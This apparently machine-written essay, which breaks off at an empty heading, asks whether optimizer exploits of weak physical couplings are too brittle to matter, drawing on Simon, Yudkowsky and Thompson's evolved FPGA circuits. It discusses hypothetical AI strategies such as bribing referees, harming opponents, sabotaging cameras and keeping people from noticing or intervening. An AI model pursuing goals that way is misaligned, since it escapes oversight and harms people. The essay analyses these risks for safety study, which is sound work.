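# Are exploits of neglected physical and systemic couplings too brittle to matter?

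## Weak couplings, domain boundaries and the claim that exploits are brittle

A coupling is an influence of one part of a system on another. It is weak when ordinary models of the system leave it out without noticeable error. Programmers don't work out how a calculation affects the brightness of the computer's power light, although on some machines the brightness does change slightly. People have to leave out such couplings to design anything, because they could not account for them all.

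Automatic search does not necessarily leave out weak couplings. An optimizer here means any process that tries candidate solutions and keeps the ones with higher scores, such as an evolutionary algorithm, a machine-learning system in training, or perhaps a future AI system that makes plans. Some optimizers have produced solutions that depend on an influence their designers had ignored. This has led writers on AI safety to worry that a strong enough optimizer with a narrow task and apparently few options could act through channels that nobody thought to guard. A common reply is that such solutions are brittle, working only on one device in one room, and so would be useless to an optimizer that has to deliver dependable results.

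To judge that reply it helps to know why weak couplings are usually safe to ignore.

### Nearly decomposable systems

The classic account is *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. Simon observed that the parts of most complex systems form clusters, and that parts interact strongly within a cluster but weakly across clusters. For example, employees deal mostly with their own department, and the forces within a molecule are stronger than those between molecules. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its clusters are weak but not negligible. Each cluster in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior.

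His example is a building with perfectly insulating outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within a room agree with one another, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. If the cubicles are all the same size, the temperature $T_i$ of cubicle $i$ follows

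$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the rate of heat flow between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of difference. It is zero if they share no wall, large if they share a partition, and no greater than some small number ε if a room wall stands between them. Take two rooms of two cubicles each, laid out in a square, with a rate of 1 per hour through partitions and 0.01 per hour through room walls. A temperature difference inside a room then halves in about 21 minutes, and a difference between the rooms in about 35 hours. Over lunch, one can study a room as if the other did not exist. Over a week, one thermometer per room is enough.

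Simon generalized this into his "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description of reality needs only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions. But he acknowledged that complex systems without this structure might largely escape human observation and understanding, and he did not try to settle how much this explains why the world appears weakly connected.

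The theorem describes a system left to itself. In the heat example, nobody opens a door at a well-chosen moment. The theorem shows that weak couplings contribute little to what happens by default, but it doesn't show how much somebody could achieve by using them. The heat equation is also linear, so a small coefficient always has a proportionally small effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog essay on Simon's later work, counts causal non-linearity, which the 1962 paper doesn't discuss, as a problem for the whole view. If one of the rooms had a sprinkler that goes off at 60 degrees, a trickle of heat through the wall that raised the temperature from 59.9 to 60.1 would flood the room.

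An example in Simon's own paper, which he used to make a point about problem solving, also shows the gap between describing a system and searching it. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so opening it by blind trial and error takes fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, someone who listens needs only about five hundred. A drawing of the lock would lose nothing by omitting the clicks, although they are nearly all that matters for opening the safe.

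### Chess without walls

The domain of a task is the set of variables and actions that the people who set the task intend it to involve, and its boundary separates these from everything else. For the safe, the domain is the dials and the combination. An in-domain solution works through the intended variables and mechanisms. A boundary-crossing exploit, or exploit for short, is a solution that works through a coupling or channel outside the domain, such as listening for clicks.

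Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses chess to show that most domains are not isolated from the rest of the world. His *Logical game* describes "logical" chess as a thought experiment in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules are the laws of physics. Real chess is open to outside influences. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a page on Arbital, the AI alignment wiki Yudkowsky helped to start, lists ways to "win" a real game. A player can choose a move that is especially likely to fool this opponent, offer the opponent candy to lose, drug or shoot the opponent, switch the pieces while nobody is looking, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. In the most elaborate example, the player makes badly designed circuits act as a radio, breaks into a nearby wireless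 network and continues from there.

A domain is called rich when its options are too many and too irregular for people to search, and when nothing they know about how it works rules out an unpleasant surprise. Even tic-tac-toe may be rich if a player can act outside the game. A perfect player can only draw against a competent human, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds the condition that the player can't turn its transistors into a radio and hire a bystander to punch the human.

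The radio example has a basis in a real experiment. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* recounts how two researchers, Bird and Layzell, set software to evolve an oscillator out of transistors and got a radio instead. The circuit used the tracks of its printed circuit board as an antenna, picked up a very faint signal from the machines around it, and amplified it. Amplification gave a weak coupling a significant effect, as the threshold did in the sprinkler example.

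Most of the chess list, though, does not involve weak couplings. Money affects a corruptible referee quite strongly, and is neglected only in that the rules of chess leave it out. The brittleness reply applies to the radio but not obviously to the bribe, so even if it is entirely correct, a good part of the list would be unaffected.

To be exploited, a coupling has to be steerable as well as real. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea that everything interacts by noting that a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon. The draft notes on Arbital say that this pull does not seem usefully controllable, because an AI could not isolate any effect of it to steer by. The practical claim on that page is also milder than the list suggests. It is that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot foresee a superintelligence's strategies, unless its options are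 as limited as reporting which statements are provable in standard set theory. The claim does not cover how reliably those strategies would work.

The simplest reason for a search to leave the domain is that there are more possible designs outside it. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, hypothesize that conventional electronics design keeps to constrained regions and never considers most of the space of possible circuits, so a search beyond those regions might find better designs. Engineers have a reason to accept these constraints. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson describes a circuit whose logic gates were not doing logic, and remarks that a digital designer must avoid many such arrangements to keep digital logic a valid model of the chip. A computer is nearly decomposable partly because its makers gave up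 other possible designs, and an optimizer that gets no credit for a tidy design has no reason to give them up.

### The reply in three parts

A perturbation is a change in conditions after the search has ended, such as a different chip, a different temperature, noise, or a person who responds. A solution is brittle if it loses most of its performance under perturbations that will occur in use. Failing at 200 degrees does not make a circuit brittle if nobody will run it at that temperature.

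Nobody seems to have set out the brittleness reply in full in print. It circulates in fragments. Assembled, it comes to three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

1. The known exploits fail under perturbation.
2. They fail because the coupling is weak, and not because the search was careless.
3. An optimizer whose score depends on robust outcomes will therefore settle on in-domain solutions.

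Suppose someone who opens safes by listening to the lock fails on a well-made safe. Well-made safes may be silent, in which case no skill would help. Or they may click very softly, and the listener practised on one loud safe and never thought of a stethoscope. If we pay the listener only for opening ninety-nine safes out of a hundred, the result may be a better ear, an honest attempt to work through the combinations (hopeless, at fifty billion billion tries), or a bribe to the locksmith. The bribe is the dependable choice here, and it is not in-domain. This seems to me the weakest point in the reply, because "dependable" and "intended" are different properties and something has to link them.

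The claim that known exploits fail gets some support from Rowhammer, an effect in which software that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, a review of 32 papers, notes that the first study, in 2014, found the effect in 110 of 129 memory modules, but that there is still no known attack using it outside academia. This evidence is only suggestive, because attackers with easier ways in would ignore Rowhammer even if it worked well.

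*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a case on the other side. Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the right one of several inputs. The platform produced a solution with too few rules to do the job by themselves. The experimenters suspected a bug, but the solution passed when they ran it on every possible case. It was using the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules as part of the computation. The solution was dependable because this neglected influence never varied. It would presumably fail on an engine with a different order, so whether to call it brittle depends on the operating range, the stated set of conditions under which a solution must work.

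The third claim relies on robustness pressure, meaning selection or training that scores a solution across many conditions instead of one. The closest published argument is in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997), which looks for robot controllers that evolve in a simulator and then work on a real machine. Any simulator has some features that correspond to reality and others that are accidents of the programming. For instance, a real sensor may return values between 0 and 13, and the programmer has to pick some way of generating them. Jakobi varies the accidental features at random from trial to trial, so a controller that scores well on every trial cannot be relying on them and must be using the features that stay the same.

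If "domain" means the features that stay fixed and "neglected coupling" means the accidental ones, this argument is nearly the third claim. But it covers only the features somebody has varied, and Jakobi warns that accidental features can be subtle and hard to spot. Hodjat's solution would have survived any number of trials unless someone thought to shuffle the rule order. A simulator's accidental features also correspond to nothing in the real world, whereas a stray radio signal physically exists.

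Some optimizers favor robust solutions to some degree. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) reports that evolution strategies, a family of algorithms that maximize the average score over many slightly altered copies of a solution, tend to find solutions that the alterations do little to harm. But the alterations are only to the solution's own parameters, so a controller could tolerate all of them and still depend on the temperature of the room.

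The expected design is also not always the more tolerant one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes physical robots that evolved to spin. Their makers, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, found that an extremely large part of the search space led to spinning, while the textbook design needed a delicate balance. Spinning crossed no domain boundary, so it is not an exploit, but it counts against the assumption that pressure for robustness pushes designs towards what the designer had in mind.

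*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason to expect familiar solutions. An AI would face the same conservation of energy and limits on heat engines as people do, so inventions it optimized within those laws may look familiar. This is plausible for power stations but less so for the chess game, where physics permits every item on the list.

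### The counter-claim

The opposing view is that exploits are brittle because the optimizers that find them are weak. A stronger optimizer would test under more conditions, work out the mechanism, measure each device and correct errors as it went, which would make the exploit dependable. Jakobi notes that engineers have long known that processes with feedback are far more robust to noise and inaccuracy than those without. Feedback can be used in out-of-domain solutions as well as in-domain ones.

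Yudkowsky leans this way, although his best-known example is more about surprise than dependability. *crazy smart computers* (2023), a blog post that quotes the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes how researchers used a hijacked security camera to film the power light of a smart card reader from 16 metres away, and deduced cryptographic keys from its flicker. The post relays Yudkowsky's comment that a superintelligence could do this kind of thing, which nobody would have predicted and which would seem to require magical powers. Anyone making the counter-claim still has to show that such an exploit would work every time, and that the extra work would be less than an in-domain solution requires. The answer may well differ from one coupling to the next.

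### Physical variation and human interference

Two kinds of change can disrupt the power-light attack. Sunlight, distance and the model of card reader vary whether or not anyone is attacking. Manufacturers may also respond to the attack by insulating the light from the main power supply or changing the cryptographic algorithm.

Physical variation means changes in conditions such as devices, temperature and noise whose likelihood does not depend on which solution the optimizer picked. Human interference means that people notice a solution and act against it, for example by patching the flaw, disqualifying the player or shutting the system down. Testing under many conditions works well for physical variation, provided the tests resemble the conditions of use. It is a much poorer guide to interference, because people may not develop a response until the exploit exists, and they then aim it at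 whatever the exploit depends on.

A solution can be robust to changes in its physical surroundings without being robust to detection, and vice versa. Switching the chess pieces works in any weather and on any board, but fails as soon as somebody watches. Bird and Layzell's radio might have gone unnoticed for years, but it worked only while neighbouring machines kept transmitting.

In-domain solutions have an advantage against interference, since nobody tries to stop a strong legal move. This is probably the best available reason to expect dependable solutions to be intended ones, and it doesn't depend on the strength of any coupling. But it doesn't guarantee that they will be. If interference lowers the score, an optimizer can raise the score by doing what people accept, or by keeping them from noticing or stepping in. The chess list already includes sabotaging the cameras.

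## How evolved circuits behaved on other chips and at other temperatures

People who call exploits brittle usually have in mind one circuit, which Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s and whose logic gates did not perform logic operations. Thompson measured a milder failure on other chips than the popular version of the story describes, in which the circuit worked on one chip and failed on any other.

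### A search on a real chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its users can rewire. It contains a grid of small units called cells. Bits in the chip's memory set what each cell computes from its inputs and which neighbours receive the result, so loading new bits turns the chip into a different circuit. Thompson used a chip with 64 × 64 cells and gave the search a 10 × 10 corner, with one input and one output. The corner's configuration took 1,800 bits. No setting of those bits could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

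The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. With a clock, it could have done this easily by counting ticks during each cycle of the tone, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought a hundred cells could not distinguish tones with cycles so much longer than the cells' delays.

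The search was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from those that score best. It started with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. Up to a constant factor, the score was

$$F \propto \left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

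where $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the slow and fast bursts, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants chosen so that a circuit scores zero if it merely connects its input to its output. Nothing in the formula refers to how the circuit works. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring of the higher-ranked strings, with 2.7 random bit changes each on average.

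No circuit in the first generation could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. After 2,550, its waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer, but by about 4,100 its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000. It had taken two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests.

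Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. A program froze cells at a constant value one by one, and left them frozen if the score did not drop. Thirty-two cells remained unfrozen, and some of them had no path of wires to the output. Freezing one of these cells, in the top-left corner, did little harm, adding stray pulses or a short delay. Freezing another, in the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely even though nothing used the result it computed. Thompson suspected that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields, both of which digital models of the chip leave out.

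### Warmer, colder and moved over

During evolution, the chip stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. Thompson later heated it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the fast tone dropped to 0 volts at 43.0 °C, and the output for the slow tone jumped to 5 volts at 23.5 °C.

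His explanation was that the circuit could measure time only by the electrical properties of its own parts, which change with temperature. At 31.2 °C the output was a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. Both limits rose and fell with the temperature. The fast tone was exactly 10.4 kHz, so for errors to appear there, the upper limit must have more than doubled over a 12-degree rise.

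The circuit mostly worked despite this large drift because the tones were a factor of ten apart. If the task had been to separate 1 kHz from 5 kHz, the same drift would have caused many more errors at 43 °C. How brittle a solution is therefore depends on the task's margin for error as well as the physics of the coupling. The circuit also failed gradually, whereas ordinary digital circuits tend to work unchanged until they approach their thermal limits and then break down suddenly.

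Thompson also wanted to know whether the circuit depended on the particular patch of silicon where it evolved, so he loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score, which means it was wrong about 3.5% of the time if its output was always at one voltage or the other. Another of the 50 circuits scored within 0.1% of perfect there. After 100 more generations (about seven hours at five seconds a test), the population was back to perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the old region, its best circuit got worse, but another member was perfect there.

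The 50 strings were closely related by then, but the small differences among them were apparently enough to compensate for the difference between two patches of silicon. *On Evolvable Hardware*, a survey by Gordon and Bentley, describes a related effect with hardware faults. Paul Layzell, who co-created the evolved radio, found that when a fault disables the best circuit, another member of the population may tolerate it. He traced this to remnants of a quite different earlier design, which the population still carried in its unused bits.

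The circuit kept most of its performance when it was moved, losing only 7%, so the move did not show that it was brittle. The errors at 23.5 and 43.0 °C did not show this either. Popular accounts exaggerate in other ways too. In one online retelling, the chip has five disconnected cells and stops telling the tones apart when the researcher disables any one of them. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* more accurately reports that moving the circuit could make it worse and that Thompson expected various amounts of degradation on other chips. Even Gordon and Bentley write, without qualification, that the design was not portable to a different chip or a different area of the same one.

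But a second region of the same chip is an easy test, because the two regions were manufactured together and shared a power supply. Thompson worried that the circuit would not work at all on another chip, and this experiment used only one chip.

### The missing timer

Thompson and Layzell later tried the circuit on another chip of the same model. It performed worse, though they gave no figure. They also spent months trying to find out how it timed the tones, and eventually called the way it worked "bizarre", as Gordon and Bentley report.

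They found that the output changed only at the end of an input pulse and settled on the right value within 200 nanoseconds. A pulse of the slow tone lasts half a millisecond, and a pulse of the fast tone lasts a tenth of that. So the circuit was responding to the length of the pulse that had just ended. But it seemed to do nothing during the pulse. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start, the feedback loops that might have kept time settled into a fixed state and stayed there until the pulse ended. Power consumption fell to its resting level. The two researchers brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time and saw no activity. They also built a detector into the chip for spikes too short to see from outside, and it registered none.

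Thompson and Layzell could not reproduce the behavior in a digital simulation, even when they varied its delays and stray capacitances. A copy made from separate chips, which imitated the FPGA's gates and their relative delays, did not work either. They ruled out several explanations, including heat from the circuit's own operation. Their best guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse and left the circuit in a slightly different starting state. The feedback loops then amplified the difference. When the pulse ended, the loops began to oscillate in one of two patterns, which the rest of the circuit turned into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood that last stage well and could simulate it. The unwired cells lay along the path of the most time-sensitive signals, where they adjusted the delays.

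So the famous disconnected cells were more of a fine adjustment. The circuit needed a timing effect that Thompson and Layzell never identified and that was missing from all their models. An optimizer working only in simulation would not have found this circuit, because the effect did not exist there. An optimizer with access to a real chip can find such a circuit without a model of the effect, but then the only way to learn which other chips the circuit works on is to try them.

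Engineers worry that an odd circuit may work for months and then slip into another mode of behavior, which a five-second test would never reveal. Although Thompson and Layzell did not know what the timer was, they could show that this was very unlikely here, because every pulse forced the circuit back into a fixed state.

### Oscillators that fared worse

Other evolved circuits depended more heavily on the conditions of the search. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a study from Bell Labs, describes a search for FPGA circuits that would switch their output on and off at a chosen frequency. The circuits scored close to their targets through aliasing, in which a fast oscillation passes for a slower one, as a fast-spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. They ran at a multiple of the target frequency, and their frequencies also depended on the temperature and the particular chip.

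These are two separate weaknesses. A trick that relies on how the experimenters measure frequency will keep working in hot or cold conditions as long as they measure it that way, but it fails when someone needs the circuit to run at the actual frequency. Sensitivity to silicon and temperature would affect the score itself.

Research of this kind nearly stopped when Xilinx, the maker of Thompson's chip, discontinued the model and manufacturers no longer published what the configuration bits meant. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed it on a cheap modern FPGA whose bit format others had worked out. They argue that the loss of the chip halted the work, and that there is no sign it had reached a dead end. If they are right, the lack of dependable evolved circuits since then is weak evidence that such circuits are impossible.

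The first oscillator was designed by hand. It was a ring of cells, each triggering the next, with no clock. On four chips of the same model, in the same room, it ran at frequencies between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of just under 6%. This gives some idea of how much nominally identical chips differ. It also shows that a clockless circuit can work on all four if its exact speed doesn't matter.

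Then they evolved an oscillator meant to produce pulses on a scale of milliseconds, like one that Thompson had made before the tone discriminator. The score was $1/|f-n|$, where $f$ is the target number of pulses per second and $n$ is the number counted. The search reached its target within 100 generations. They loaded the winning circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed to near its usual operating temperature. Both effects were reversible.

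This circuit is brittle by any definition, and it is better evidence for the brittleness reply than Thompson's. It failed completely under changes that ordinary electronics has to cope with. But the search that produced it used an undemanding test, which counted pulses over one second on one chip and did not require them to come at regular intervals. The winning circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular moments, and even on the chip where it evolved, the count was off target by as much as 100. Whitley and colleagues list the one-second test among the possible causes of the failure. They did not identify the physical effects that the circuit used, so the failure cannot be attributed to a particular weak coupling. They were still working on a recreation of the tone discriminator when they wrote.

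### Five chips at once

Each of these circuits evolved in a search that tested candidates on one chip in one room. Thompson proposed a remedy as soon as he saw the results of his first experiment. He would test each candidate on about ten FPGAs from separate batches, held at different temperatures by electric heat pumps and run at varying supply voltages, and score it on how well it did under all these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would be no slower. He did not promise success, since no set of tests could include every combination of conditions, but he saw good reason to think that generalizing could be made easier for evolution than specializing. Thompson and colleagues later presented a similar strategy for tailoring robustness to the task, the circuit and the medium.

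In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) took the final population of the first experiment and evolved it further on five different FPGAs. According to Gordon and Bentley, he wanted the circuits to tolerate variation in temperature, power supply, fabrication, packaging, surrounding electronics, output load and position on the chip. He kept the FPGAs at the limits of this operating range. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

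The survey does not define "case." If Thompson repeated the run five times, four successes would be a strong result. If the cases are the five chips, the circuit still failed on one of the chips it had trained on. The phrase "a level of robustness" is also vague compared with the precise figures from the first experiment.

Even so, the run counts against the idea that a circuit of this type has to be fragile. The new circuits still had no clock, so they had to time the tones with the physical properties of their own parts, as the first one had, and those properties differ from chip to chip. The tolerant circuits also descended from a population that had specialized on one chip, so the search did not have to discard that work. The survey does not report whether they still used the unidentified timing effect or had moved to another clockless method that varies less. If they still used the effect,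 then a stronger search made an exploit dependable. A switch to a less variable method would be closer to what the brittleness reply predicts, because the search would have replaced the exploit.

Engineers can work around this brittleness by evolving a new circuit when conditions change. Tech Briefs reports that when a logic gate evolved at 27 °C misbehaved on being heated to 180 °C, engineers evolved a new one for the higher temperature.

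### The optional clock

*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a similar experiment, which again tested candidates across the operating range. This time the chip also had a steady 6 MHz clock signal, which the search could use or ignore. According to Gordon and Bentley, the evolved circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation of the design behaved exactly like the real circuit.

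No simulation had ever reproduced the first circuit, but a purely digital model includes everything this one needed. The search produced a solution in the intended domain even though nobody had required a digital one and it could still have used stray capacitance or the power wiring. This is the best experimental support for the third claim of the brittleness reply, that an optimizer scored on robust outcomes will settle on in-domain solutions.

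But the search may have come back to the digital domain because engineers designed that domain to be robust. A logic gate is physically an amplifier. If designers give every gate time to swing fully to high or low before anything reads its output, they can treat the voltages as ones and zeros and ignore small differences between gates. Manufacturers guarantee that this will hold over a stated range of temperatures and voltages. People thus drew the boundary of the digital domain around behavior that stays the same from chip to chip, so a search for such behavior has a good chance of ending up inside it.

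The clocked circuit is evidence about domains that people defined by what works reliably. Many other domains, such as chess, are defined by what the rules permit, and the circuit gives much less reason to expect the same result in them.

The circuit also differed from what an engineer would have drawn, and its simulated waveforms were full of brief transient signals. Thompson took this as a hint that evolution can find digital circuits that are just as portable as other digital circuits but lie outside the part of digital design that people explore.

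The clock gives some support to the other side of the argument. Keeping time was the hardest part of the original task, and the first circuit drifted with temperature because it had no steady reference. The later circuit had an external 6 MHz clock, which ticks 6,000 times per cycle of a 1 kHz tone and 600 times per cycle of a 10 kHz tone, on any chip and at any temperature, provided that the clock's source is stable. Because this run combined the clock with varied testing, we can't tell which of the two brought the solution back to the digital domain. The five-chip run had varied testing without a clock. A run with a clock on a single chip would help separate the two effects.

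Bird and Layzell's radio also relied on an outside signal. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), it had no internal feedback loops to set its rhythm and took the rhythm from the hum of a nearby computer instead. The experimenters had supplied the 6 MHz signal as a stable reference, whereas the hum was there by accident. A search that needs a steady reference may use whichever one is available, and whether the result is in-domain may depend on whether the experimenters have provided a legitimate one.

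### Simulation as one more condition

A simulator can be seen as another environment in which a circuit has to work. Gordon and Bentley describe circuits that failed to transfer between simulation and hardware, in both directions. John Koza's group evolved many analog circuits in a simulator but could not build them, because the simulator allowed conditions such as extremely high currents that real components cannot carry. Adrian Stoica and colleagues evolved transistor networks on real hardware and found that they might not work in simulation.

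Stoica's group responded with a method they called mixtrinsic evolution. In each generation they tested some candidates on the chip and the rest in the simulator. A design that depends on an effect missing from the simulator will eventually score badly when it or its descendants are tested there, and one that depends on a flaw in the simulator will score badly on the chip. The surviving designs work in both, so in practice they use the physics that the simulator's developers chose to include. This is an easy way to keep a search near the intended domain without first listing the forbidden couplings.

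The same group pointed out that the method also works in reverse. If the score rewards circuits for behaving differently on the chip than in the simulator, the search will look for physical effects that the simulator leaves out. With the same equipment, an optimizer could therefore search for unmodelled couplings directly instead of finding them by chance.

Some engineers instead restrict which circuits can evolve. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Japan evolved logic circuits in simulation without allowing feedback, so no candidate could depend on the exact timing of its gates, and the circuits behaved the same way on the real chip. This gives more certainty than selection does, but it rules out circuits like Thompson's discriminator, whose working parts contained many feedback loops.

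Testing under varied conditions does not always produce a general solution. Gordon and Bentley contrast the five-chip run with an experiment by Miller and Thomson, who tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, a task with only 64 possible inputs. When they scored circuits on a fixed subset of these inputs, evolution did not find one that was correct on the rest. Drawing a new random subset every generation did not help either.

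A likely reason is that each line of a multiplication table carries about as much information as any other, as Imamura, Foster and Krings observed of such functions, so a circuit can evolve to get most lines right without getting much better at the rest. Chips of the same model are much more alike than the lines of a table. Their parts differ in speed by only a few percent, so a circuit that works on five chips at the extremes of their operating range will probably work on a sixth.

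## How testing under varied conditions changes which solution wins

Thompson's five-chip run scored each circuit on several chips and at several temperatures. This kind of scoring can make either an in-domain solution or a sturdier exploit win.

### Averages and worst cases

Let $f(x, d)$ be the performance of solution $x$ when conditions differ by $d$ from those in which the search found it. In the simplest case $d$ is a single number, such as a difference in temperature. A search on one device in one room scores $f(x, 0)$. Robustness pressure usually replaces this with the average over the perturbations in the tests:

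$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x, d)]$$

A stricter score is the worst case, $\min_d f(x, d)$, the lowest performance anywhere in the operating range. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) contrasts robust control, in which engineers design for the worst case within stated bounds, with training in randomized simulations, which accounts for the whole range.

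Suppose an in-domain solution scores 0.80 under all conditions. An exploit scores a perfect 1 where the search found it, and less as conditions move away:

$$f(d) = e^{-d^2/2w^2}$$

Here $w$ is the exploit's tolerance. At $d = w$ the score has dropped to 0.61, and at $d = 2w$ to 0.14. If $d$ follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $s$, the exploit's average is

$$F = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + s^2}}$$

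The in-domain solution wins only when $s$, the standard deviation of the test temperatures, exceeds $0.75w$, where $w$ is the exploit's tolerance. For a tolerance of 10 degrees, the standard deviation must be more than 7.5 degrees. A better in-domain solution needs less variation to beat the exploit. One that scores 0.95 wins when $s$ exceeds about $0.33w$, or 3.3 degrees in this example.

For a fixed $w$, this supports the third claim of the brittleness reply, because enough variation always defeats the exploit. But $w$ is part of the exploit's design, which a search can change. Doubling $w$ also doubles the threshold, to 15 degrees against the first in-domain solution. When all tests take place under one condition, $F$ equals 1 whatever $w$ is, so the score doesn't favor a more tolerant exploit. Once $s$ is above zero, $F$ rises with $w$, so varied tests count against exploits but also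 select for more tolerant ones. The outcome depends on whether a more tolerant version exists and whether the search finds it before settling on the in-domain solution.

Under worst-case scoring, if the operating range extends two standard deviations either way, the in-domain solution wins once $s$ exceeds about a third of $w$, instead of three quarters. But this threshold also doubles when $w$ does.

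An exploit can win on average and still fail at the edges. With $s$ at half of $w$, the exploit averages 0.89 and wins, although it does worse than the in-domain solution in about 18% of conditions. Some training methods compromise by averaging over only the worst fraction of trials. When Muratore and colleagues tested one of these methods, it performed somewhat worse under ordinary conditions but better under difficult ones such as low friction.

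Adding a new kind of variation can lower an exploit's average performance as much as widening an old one. Suppose temperature and supply voltage vary independently, each with $s$ equal to half of $w$, and the exploit's performance is the product of the two curves. Its average falls to exactly 0.80, which ties with the competing solution. A third kind of variation lowers it to 0.72. To win again, the exploit has to become more tolerant of at least one of the three, and the easiest improvement may be in a condition that nobody thought important.

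### Evolution and broad peaks

Evolutionary search favors tolerant designs to some extent even when nobody varies the tests. Thompson (1995), in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, demonstrated this on strings of five bits. The string 00000 scored 10, but every other string within three bit changes of it scored zero. The string 11111 scored only 9, but the five strings one change away from it each scored 5. All 30 members of the population started at 00000, the best string, and each offspring had one random bit change on average. After 200 generations, the population had nearly always moved to 11111 and the strings near it.

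The reason is that offspring are rarely exact copies. With this mutation rate, a copy of 00000 stays intact only about a third of the time. Copies of 00000 score about 3.3 on average, compared with about 5.0 for copies of 11111. So the search in effect maximizes a version of $F$ in which the perturbations are the search's own mutations. When Thompson always let the best string survive unchanged, as he later did in the tone-discriminator run, the population still moved if the scores were noisy enough.

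As with evolution strategies, this makes solutions tolerant only of changes, such as a stuck memory bit, that resemble those the search itself makes. The benefit was also small in a more typical setting, random landscapes where the effect of each bit depended on ten others. There, a single mutation reduced the fitness of evolved solutions only 5% less than that of equally good solutions that Thompson had found by exhaustive search. He did not know whether the effect was large enough to be useful. To make solutions tolerate other kinds of fault, he proposed including those faults in the tests.

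### Making unwanted features unreliable

Jakobi's method for evolving robot controllers varies a simulator's accidental features so widely from trial to trial that controllers have to ignore them. It also slightly varies the features that controllers may rely on, because no model of them is exact.

In one of Jakobi's experiments, a small wheeled robot passed a lamp on one side of a corridor and then had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator represented the junction by moving the robot out of one straight corridor and into the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. Within range of that stretch of wall, the robot's simulated sensors returned high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest. An evolved controller made the correct turn in all 60 trials in a real maze.

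In a second experiment, variation in the tests mattered more than realism. A camera-guided robot had to approach a triangle and avoid a square under lamps that flashed at different rates. Controllers that had evolved earlier on the real robot were about 80% reliable in the right lighting but failed completely under the lamps. The controller from Jakobi's crude but varied simulation succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials.

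The variation has to differ between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and others had added more noise to a simulation than the real robot would meet, and had used the same noise in every trial. Controllers evolved that used this noise, and they failed on the real robot. But if there is too much variation, nothing reliable evolves. This happened run after run with the camera-guided robot until Jakobi switched to a different type of neural network.

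The method still covers only the features the designer has listed, and Jakobi calls identifying them the hardest part. So varied testing can enforce the limits a designer has set on what a solution may exploit, but it will not find features the designer overlooked.

The same reasoning appears in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026), which describes training a humanoid robot on depth images with added noise, missing patches and small camera movements to encourage it to rely on "stable geometric structure".

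### Many weak features and one common shift

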